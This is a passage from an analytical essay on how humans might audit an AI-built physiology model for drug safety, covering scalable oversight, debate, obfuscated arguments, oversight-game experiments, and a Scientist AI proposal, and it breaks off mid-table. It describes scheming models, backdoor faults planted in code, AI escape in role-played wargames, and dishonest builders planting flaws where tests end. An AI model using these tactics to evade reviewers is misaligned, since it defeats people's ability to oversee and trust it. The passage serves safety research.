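One person reading 150 lines an hour could get through the two-million-line physiology model in about 13,000 hours. Even a 10-million-line model would take only about 67,000 hours, or 33 person-years. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple expected the much larger project of modelling the world to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

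Software engineers do read code at about this speed when looking for errors. Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM in the 1970s, reported rates of roughly 100 to 150 lines an hour. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk found in 2009 that reviewers were effective at 200 lines an hour or less. But in Fagan's method, about four people read the code separately and then go through it together, so each line takes about eight times as many person-hours as it would with a single reader. The 10 million lines would then take around 270 person-years. A large drug company employs tens of thousands of people, so it could still do this.

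Fagan's inspectors compared code with a design that other engineers had written, but the toxicologists have to compare the model with the human body, which is harder. If one line in 100 contains a claim that takes a day to check against published research, the 10 million lines contain 100,000 such claims, and checking them would take another 400 person-years. Some claims would also need new experiments.

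Reviewing the interactions between parts could take far longer than reviewing the parts individually. A model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs, which would take about 250 person-years to review at an hour each. Three parts can also interact in a way that no two of them do, and reviewing all of the roughly 166 million groups of three at the same rate would take about 83,000 person-years.

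Assume-guarantee reasoning makes this manageable by limiting which parts can affect each other. If each part has ten declared neighbours, reviewers have only 5,000 connections to check. The model then implies that the other 494,500 pairs have no direct effect on each other. Engineers can often make this true, for instance by running two programs on separate computers, but toxicologists can only look for evidence that it is true of the body, and may not know where to look. In the late 1980s, researchers who used grapefruit juice to hide the taste of alcohol in a drug study discovered by accident that the juice could greatly raise the amount of the drug in the blood.

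### How many errors reviewers find

The cost estimate also assumes that a specialist who reads a faulty part will notice the fault. Medical journals have tested something similar with peer reviewers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight errors to a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. A few found four or five, but many found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

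*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some took a short training course between papers, but it had only a slight effect. A later Cochrane review of ten studies also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. In a study of real faults, cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

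These results probably understate what paid auditors could do. Journal reviewers are usually volunteers with other work, and editors want a recommendation rather than a complete list of errors. Software inspectors try to find every error, and they get better results. The reviewers in Kemerer and Paulk's study found more than half of the defects in code when they read at most 200 lines an hour. Fagan reported that inspections caught about 80% of the errors found in one program at the insurer Aetna, though this excludes any errors that nobody noticed.

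Adding reviewers helps catch some errors much more than others. If ten reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing an error, all ten will miss it only about 3% of the time. If each has a 2% chance, all ten will miss it 82% of the time. Detection rates also varied by error in the *BMJ* trial, where reviewers noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments more often than any other major error. In the physiology model, an arithmetic error might be easy to find, but a missing enzyme would be much harder because every line the reviewer reads could be correct.

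### A review of a safety case

AI companies have begun to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Reviewing a safety case resembles auditing a world model more closely than reviewing a medical paper does, because the reviewers must decide whether many separate claims add up to safety. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

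The argument had two branches. The first was that an AI system would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm in this way. The second, based on test results, was that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or four person-months. At one stage, two of them took a branch each, checked the logic of every element and then criticised each other's work.

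The reviewers found serious problems. The first branch relied on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But in 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after running faulty code for 45 minutes. Neither disaster required stealth. The case also did not define severe harm or specify which software, users and permissions it covered.

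Google DeepMind's wider safety framework assesses misuse, misalignment and the automation of AI research separately. The reviewers pointed out that this leaves out combinations, such as a person misusing a system that is also misaligned. A specialist could approve the assessment of any one category without noticing this omission, much as the cardiologist could approve the heart part without knowing about the liver's by-product.

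Six people found all this in little time and with very limited help from the developer, which is encouraging. Taken together, their notes from a first reading of the case already contained many of their main concerns. Reviewers with more experience in AI and safety assurance noticed more at that stage. But nobody knows how many problems the case contained, so we can't calculate what share the reviewers found. Reviewing a world model with 1,000 parts would take about 330 person-years if each part needed four person-months.

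Even after specialists have approved every part, someone must decide whether to use the model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues write that when the stakes are high, understanding will probably be spread across many people and documents. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain and challenge the safety argument, and write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. For example, a regulator might write that she cannot follow the heart part and relies on two cardiologists who can. The researchers have designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

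### Fuzzy modularity

Climate scientists have long built models by joining code that different teams write for the atmosphere, the ocean, the land and the sea ice. In 2010, the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that the modularity of these models is "fuzzy". Modellers adjust the parts until the whole behaves realistically, and an adjustment to one part may compensate for a fault in another. How well a part works therefore depends on the parts around it. Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that when the whole model fails, scientists cannot trace the failure to a particular part.

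This problem affects the physiology model that underestimated both how fast the liver makes a toxic by-product and how fast healthy kidneys remove it. In a modular version, one error would be in the liver part and the other in the kidney part. A liver specialist who corrected the liver error would make the whole model's predictions worse for most patients. The other builders might then conclude that the correction was a mistake and undo it.

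Some philosophers think this is too pessimistic about what scientists can trace. In 2023, Ryan O'Loughlin examined how climate scientists find out why their models give different results, and argued that these scientists understand their models better than some philosophers have recognised. For example, melting snow adds to warming because it exposes ground that absorbs more sunlight, and climate models have long given different estimates of how much warming it adds. Researchers traced much of the difference to how the models represent snow-covered land with trees. They could do this because they understood the physics of snow and could compare many models. Toxicologists with a single AI-built model of unfamiliar biology would have neither advantage.

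Fuzziness also depends on how people build a model. They could set the numbers in each part using only measurements of that part, such as how fast liver cells in a dish break down the molecule, and leave them unchanged after joining the parts. The whole model might then predict less accurately, but its errors would be easier to trace. If an AI system instead adjusts all the parts together to match patients' outcomes, errors in one part are likely to compensate for errors in another. Specialists could look for such errors by replacing one part with a version they know to be better. If the model's predictions get worse, another part has probably been compensating for the old one.

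### Parts that match no human concept

A specialist can audit a part only if it describes something a human could specialise in. An AI-built model might divide the body into enzymes and organs, as pharmacologists do, or contain a part that tracks an unnamed pattern across 40 proteins.

Chess provides some evidence about how far such a model would differ from human knowledge. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and became far better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still find many human chess concepts in its neural network. This suggests that an AI system can arrive at familiar concepts without being taught them.

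Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans did not have. They searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones. They counted a concept as useful only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it, and this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these did not seem new enough compared with human games.

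Four of the world's best grandmasters tried to learn 13 of the concepts. They first attempted puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
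| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their overall score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier and more detailed account, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying its solutions, but missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. The concept involved using extra space on the board to make up for having fewer pieces. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

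This is evidence that experts can learn something new from a superhuman system. But the study was small, and Schut and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general. They had compared the weaker version of AlphaZero with a copy trained on random positions, but had no similar comparison for the grandmasters. The selection also makes it hard to know how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could learn, because it kept only concepts that another learner could pick up from examples. The 97.6% that were filtered out were not necessarily beyond human understanding, since many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

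An auditor would also need to understand a concept much better than the grandmasters did. The researchers found the concepts difficult to put into words, and a toxicologist who correctly applied a new biological concept in 47% of cases could hardly confirm that the model always used it correctly. The toxicologist would also have to judge whether the model is right about the liver, whereas the grandmasters did not have to judge whether AlphaZero was right, because their answers were marked against its moves.

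Specialists may not have to understand how every part works internally. If an unreadable part takes in a dose and predicts a concentration in the blood, they can still state its assumption and guarantee in ordinary units and test the guarantee on patients. They would face the usual difficulties with rare harms and new molecules, but they could check that part separately from the rest of the model. This works only where the connections between parts carry quantities people can measure. If the part passes 500 unnamed numbers to neighbouring parts, specialists can neither read what it does nor test it in a laboratory.

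## Using AI systems to help humans review the model

Specialists may be unable to follow part of the physiology model, or may miss a mistake in it. They could ask other AI systems to explain that part, search it for errors, or argue against the system that built it. They would then be using AI outputs they cannot fully check to judge another AI output, so this validation is a form of scalable oversight. It could still be easier than judging molecules one by one.

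### Learning the prior

In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way for humans to supervise the building of a model from more data than they could study. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A neural network may learn to call any dog a husky if the bottom half of the picture is white, and it will then fail on huskies standing on grass. People who had never heard of huskies would still prefer the rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", even though both rules fit the photographs equally well.

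Christiano's proposal puts this preference into the training. Let *z* be a written body of hypotheses about the world, and let the data consist of questions *x* with known answers *y*. Machine learning searches for the *z* with the highest value of:

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

*P*(*z*) is how plausible humans find the hypotheses before seeing the data (their prior). *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is how likely they would find the answer *y* if they assumed *z* was true, and the sum runs over all the data. Up to a constant, the total is the log of the probability that someone reasoning by Bayes' theorem would give *z* after seeing all the data. Humans can't make all these judgements, so they make a sample of them, and AI models learn from the sample to predict the rest. Once the search has found the best *z*, humans use it to answer new questions, and another model learns to imitate those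 answers.

In the drug example, *z* would be the physiology model, written for people to read. Nobody would have to study millions of patient records. Doctors would estimate, one patient at a time, how likely liver failure would be if *z* were true, and toxicologists would judge how plausible *z* was.

The formula also shows how much the human prior matters. Suppose toxicologists consider one account of the liver 1,000 times more plausible than another. The less plausible account will still end up more probable if it gives twice the probability to the actual outcome for each of ten patients and does equally well on the rest, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With millions of records, the data will therefore outweigh the prior on most points. The prior matters where the data fit several accounts about equally well, which includes many questions about new kinds of molecule. Toxicologists' judgment is a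 better basis for answering those questions than accidents of the network's design, but toxicologists may be wrong, as doctors once were about the cause of stomach ulcers.

Toxicologists would also struggle to judge how plausible a two-million-line text is. Barnes hopes that AI systems can read such a text for people and show them the relevant passages, but notes that the system doing the reading would have to be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want. A system that isn't aligned could leave out a passage that would have changed the toxicologists' minds.

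Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes doubts that written instructions could help a person work out how proteins fold, and suggests that *z* could instead be a neural network with notes on what each part detects. A snow detector might be mislabeled as a husky detector, but a person could catch the mistake by noticing that it responds without any sign of ears or a tail. Toxicologists could check the variable `liver_failure` in the same way, if they knew which signs of liver failure ought to affect it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats how to represent such large background models as the central issue, and Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

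### How a debate narrows a dispute

Debate is one method that might help people judge a text they cannot read in full. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other in front of a human. The agents take turns making short statements, and the human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

In a debate about the physiology model, one debater could claim that the model contains no error that would make a certificate false, and the other could try to find one. Suppose the critic says that the model ignores what gut bacteria do to a certain kind of molecule. The defender cites a laboratory study in which bacteria left such molecules unchanged. The critic replies that the study kept the bacteria in open air, which kills most species that live in the gut. The toxicologist judging the debate now only has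 to read how the study was done. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example about a large change to a piece of software, in which the judge ends up checking the version of a single library.

Debate could save reviewers a lot of reading. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument is six levels deep, it has a million claims at the lowest level, but a debate follows a single path of six steps. The hope is that the critic will always choose the path that leads to a flaw.

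*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests of the idea in which people debated physics problems and other people judged the debates. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers introduced a fixed structure of claims and objections. Some also made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this with AI debaters, researchers could save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent could then ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy would answer without information about which meaning would help later.

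### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can split that claim in two, saying that it has no prime factor below some number and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these is false, but would have to factorise RSA-2048 to say which. The debater can keep splitting each claim in two. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, nearly all true, and a judge who checks a few will probably find nothing wrong.

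Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why the error is so hard to find. But they believed they could construct convincing obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Honest arguments could look much the same. Two that they drew up each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide correctly. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

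The claim that a world model leaves out nothing dangerous has neither property. A single missing enzyme makes it false, and a defender can divide it into thousands of narrower claims, such as "nothing is missing from the account of bile". A critic may be fairly sure that something is missing somewhere and still lose the dispute over each narrower claim.

Debate is also limited to what the debaters know or can discover. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method for learning anything that an AI system knows, which would help if the system knew about the enzyme but had not mentioned it. If neither debater is aware of the enzyme, neither will bring it up. Some correct knowledge is also hard to defend in a debate. Experts are often right to be confident because of their long experience, but they can't break their reasons into steps a layperson could check. Learning the prior is partly an attempt to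 deal with this kind of knowledge.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. A prover divides a claim into *q* smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and marks the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. They repeat this for *d* levels, until the claims are simple enough for a human to judge directly. The prover earns points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it is wrong.

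Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. This implies that the prover's overall claim fails. To gain much, the prover would have to find a claim for which 10% is badly wrong, which it cannot do.

The main result depends on a condition called stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of turning out differently, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ*ε of changing. For most questions where a capable prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is stable, an honest prover can then be sure of an average score of at least:

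1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹

Against any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average score over all the questions down to at most:

*P*(the prover's answer is correct)/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + η

η is a small number that shrinks as the estimator does more computing. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but the amount is practical if *q* is small. Training a prover to score well therefore gives it an incentive to answer correctly. The second result holds without stability, so using the protocol on an unstable argument is safe, though an honest prover may lose.

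To illustrate stability, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its smaller claims to be true, *ρ* is 10. With three levels, the honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/256 in the first case and 1/10,000 in the second. The smaller the score, the more debates it takes to tell honest provers from dishonest ones. When *ρ* is as large as *q*, the protocol offers little advantage over checking all of the smallest claims.

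Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write formal proofs for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, and debate claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Much of the physiology model would suit this division of work. For example, forty experiments might support an estimate of an enzyme's speed, and the estimate would still hold without a few of them. But neither method suits the claim that no harmful mechanism is missing. It depends on every part of the body, so debate is a poor fit, and it can't be formally proved because it is about real patients.

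The guarantee is also only that a well-trained prover will answer most questions from some distribution correctly, whereas the toxicologists need the right answer about one particular model. It also depends on humans judging the smallest claims correctly. The theorem's history is another reason for caution about review. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the six authors later found and fixed the mistake.

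### Oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen system gets stronger. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop or catch the other, which they called Houdini. From the results, they gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is:

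1/(1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*₉)/400))

*E*ₕ is Houdini's rating in the game and *E*₉ is the Guard's. If Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers measured the models' general strength by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general strength. They also allowed oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. The table gives their estimates of success when Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's, using the best number of stages.

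| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate overstates its advantage over the others, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger models were better judges but not noticeably better at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often as Houdini only because more of their faults worked as intended. Their working faults were no harder for guards to spot than those of weaker models.

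Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to reviewing a world model, since the Guard reads a program that may be wrong on purpose. But Engels and colleagues note that the faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to humans. All the Guards were AI models, and each had to judge a program after one reading. People reviewing a physiology model could take years, run experiments and ask for a second opinion, so they might do much better. But the programs in the game were short solutions to coding problems, and every fault was somewhere in the code, whereas the physiology model has two million lines and its worst fault may be an omission.

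A gap of 400 points is also hard to interpret. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, and nobody knows how far above a toxicologist a superhuman model of the body would score. The estimates are better evidence that success depends heavily on the task than that any particular review would fail 90% of the time.

### Experiments with human judges

Two studies compared debate with advice from a single AI system that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

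In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The AI systems were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and could cite scientific sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the possible dangers of mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Its five experiments had 507 participants in total.

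| Study | Help from AI | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. Rahman and colleagues also found that when people started with the right answer and an adviser then argued for the wrong one, only about half kept the right answer. This is a reason not to let the system that built the physiology model be the only one to explain it to the toxicologists.

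But people were still wrong about 30% of the time after debate in one study and 42% in the other, on questions with only two possible answers. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helped people answer a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Such carryover matters for a large model because reviewers could debate only a small share of its claims and would have to draw conclusions about the others.

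Replacing the human judges with AI would allow many more debates, but the evidence on how well AI judges perform is mixed. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the humans. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been due to chance. The debaters in both studies had also been told to argue a side but had not been trained to win. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weak AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

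### What changes when the object of review is a model

Toxicologists could also use debate to review molecules one at a time, but spending ten hours on each of 5,000 molecules would take 50,000 hours. If they spent all those hours reviewing the model instead, an obfuscated argument made of 1,024 small claims would no longer be a problem, because they could check every claim at an hour each. The builders can also correct an error as soon as somebody finds it, which improves every later certificate.

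Extra time also makes it possible to use more judges. If 101 people each had an independent 70% chance of judging a claim correctly, the majority would be wrong less than once in 50,000 claims. Carro and colleagues found that groups improved from 45.8% to 65.3% when some people's votes were given more weight than others'. However, toxicologists who went to similar universities and read the same debate are far from independent. If a false claim fools most of them, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

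Reviewers can use forecasts to settle disputes without relying on anyone's judgement of the arguments. An AI critic that disputes the model's account of gut bacteria can name a measurement for which its prediction differs from the model's, and a laboratory can take that measurement. If the critic's prediction is right, it doesn't matter whether the critic is trustworthy or persuasive. Testing a single proposed molecule, by contrast, might settle only whether that molecule was safe.

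However, the model is enormous, and a planner can exploit any error that reviewers miss. Catching 95 of 100 dangerous errors in the model may therefore protect patients less than catching 95% of dangerous molecules. The extra hours may have to go into a far more thorough review just to reach the same level of safety.

AI reviewers are likely to be most useful for finding errors that people can then confirm. A reviewer that pointed out the missing enzyme would be useful even if it were wrong nine times out of ten, because laboratories could discard its false alarms. To approve the model, though, toxicologists have to treat the absence of further findings as evidence that it is sound. That evidence is good only if the reviewers would probably have found and reported a serious error, and a debate about the model does not show how likely that was.

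## Honest errors, planted flaws and independent builders

When reviewers stop finding errors, how much they can conclude depends on how the errors got there. A builder doing its best makes mistakes unknowingly, but one trying to get certain molecules to pass could add mistakes on purpose, and would put them where reviewers were unlikely to look.

### What testing reveals about each

Suppose an honest builder makes 100 mistakes, each of which affects 1 molecule in 1,000. Testers who compare the model with experiments on 1,000 random molecules would find about 63 of the mistakes, and testing 3,000 molecules would reveal about 95. They could also estimate how many remain. If one team finds 50 mistakes and a second team, working separately, finds 40, including 20 that the first team also found, then the second team found 40% of the first team's mistakes. It probably found about 40% of all the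 mistakes too, so there are about 100 in total, of which about 30 remain to be found.

Planted flaws would make this estimate worthless. A builder that knew roughly which molecules people would test could make the model right about all of those and wrong only about a kind that nobody had a reason to test. Both teams would miss the flaw, and their lists would overlap as much as before. In theory, a learned model can have flaws that no feasible test would reveal.

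Testing a random sample of the molecules that doctors will use still bounds the error rate, whatever the builder's motives. Those motives matter when people generalise beyond the sample, for example by assuming that a model is probably right about a new molecule because it was right about 5,000 familiar ones. A dishonest builder might plant errors that begin exactly where the tests end, which an honest builder's mistakes are unlikely to do. Toxicologists who distrusted the builder would have to bound the largest error anywhere in the model instead of the average error.

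### Scientist AI

One response is to use a builder that has no reason to plant flaws. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories to explain data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could also use it to check another AI system's actions and block any that were too likely to violate some plausible reading of a safety rule.

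Several features of the design are meant to keep the system from having goals. Training fits the system to a fixed set of data, so it can't improve its score by changing the world. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to carry out a long plan. People can also ask it what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, so the answer can't be a way of influencing events.

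The system might still favour a theory that explains the data but contains a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because a hidden agenda would make the theory longer, and Scientist AI would treat longer theories as less probable. Ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable before the system considered any data. Planning would also use computing power that the system needs for prediction. They accept that this threat needs more research. The argument assumes that having goals doesn't help a system predict, which some researchers doubt.

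Bengio's organisation, LawZero, has since developed the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that training never favour a predictor because of what happens after people use its predictions. It also proposes labelling the training data to separate "someone wrote that this drug is safe" from "this drug is safe". The system should then learn to estimate whether claims are true instead of imitating the people who make them.

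They prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Take all the predictors that training could start from, and group together those that fit the data about equally well. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share. Then:

*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because the harms it considers would take many coordinated wrong answers, or very large errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards harm. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement. The authors also acknowledge that it is hard to confirm from a system's behavior that its training met their requirement, so people would have to inspect the training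 process itself. That may be easier than inspecting the finished model, since human engineers can write the training code.

The theorem fits the drug example poorly. It concerns harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction, but one mistaken prediction about one molecule is enough for a false certificate. It also leaves out honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as omitting an enzyme. And it measures danger against the best inference from the available data, which may itself be wrong. Toxicologists would have to look for honest errors even if Scientist AI worked as intended. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification and operational controls.

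### Whether a pure predictor could scheme

In their exchange about guaranteed safe AI, Greenblatt also questioned Skalse's assumption that the world model would not turn against people. Skalse thought a model was unlikely to become a schemer unless it was trained on tasks that involve pursuing goals, or trained to imitate something that might scheme, such as a human. He agreed that guaranteeing it wasn't a schemer would require more, such as a readable model or a mathematical result about how the model learns.

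Greenblatt guessed that there would not be much of a real distinction between a world model and an agent in practice. He argued that to reason well about the world, an AI system has to be an agent in the way a person is when thinking, for instance by choosing which line of thought to pursue. But he also thought that if people could make a copy of an AI system that was just as smart but had no goals, the copy could monitor the original, and scheming would no longer be a substantial threat. Both of them therefore thought a goal-free predictor would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether a highly capable one was likely to exist.

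Skalse's reply is most convincing for a network trained only to predict laboratory measurements, because such a network has little opportunity to learn about deception. It is less convincing if a language model writes the physiology model as a program. The program itself doesn't scheme, but the language model learned from human text, which includes examples of deception, and its developers may also have trained it to pursue goals.

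Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, has criticised a similar proposal. A commenter on one of his essays suggested keeping a system's learned world model, discarding the part that pursues goals, and simulating plans inside the model to see whether they would kill people. Byrnes asked him to imagine a model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections. One connection might mean that cars with a certain brand of tyre often have a certain style of hubcap, but people would see only two node numbers and a strength of 0.16209. A plan would be a list of a few thousand such numbers. Byrnes asked how anyone would work out from the list whether the plan would kill 200 million people.

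He also pointed out that a system working at human speed would consult and edit its model about five times a second, so having humans inspect every edit would slow it down enormously. This second problem is less serious for the physiology model, which can stay fixed while people review it. But the first problem remains even if the builder is perfectly honest, because removing a system's goals doesn't label its concepts. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this problem by stating its theories in ordinary language, but LawZero acknowledges in its paper that the predictor could hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

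Byrnes also doubts that people could discard the goal-seeking part and keep the competence. When a proof strategy fails, a mathematician is less likely to try it on the next similar problem. Byrnes regards this as reinforcement learning and thinks it is essential to figuring anything out. If he is right, a system that discovers new biology may need some goal-directed thinking, though the goal of solving a biology problem is very different from the goal of deceiving toxicologists.

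### Knight and Leveson's experiment

If people can't be sure of any single builder, they can commission several models and compare them. Suppose two models each wrongly pass a harmful molecule with probability *p*. If they fail independently, both pass it with probability *p*². With *p* at 1 in 1,000, that is one in a million. If their errors have correlation ρ, the probability is instead:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

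A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent models.

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Working without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random cases. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in the geometry.

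The students had not copied from each other, but some cases were harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of cases, and all their failures are among the hardest 2%, where each program has an independent 50% chance of failing. Both will then fail on 0.5% of all cases, which is 50 times the 0.01% that *p*² gives. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also attributes the shared failures to programmers reading an ambiguous specification the same way and using similar designs.

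Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 versions, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

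Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. If the versions had failed independently, the group average would have been less than one. About 68% of the possible groups never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single version. Without the correct answers, nobody could tell which groups had failed.

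### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

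Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They asked models to judge which of two answers was better and compared the models' choices with trusted labels. They measured how much independent information a group of judges provides by dividing the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors.

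| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
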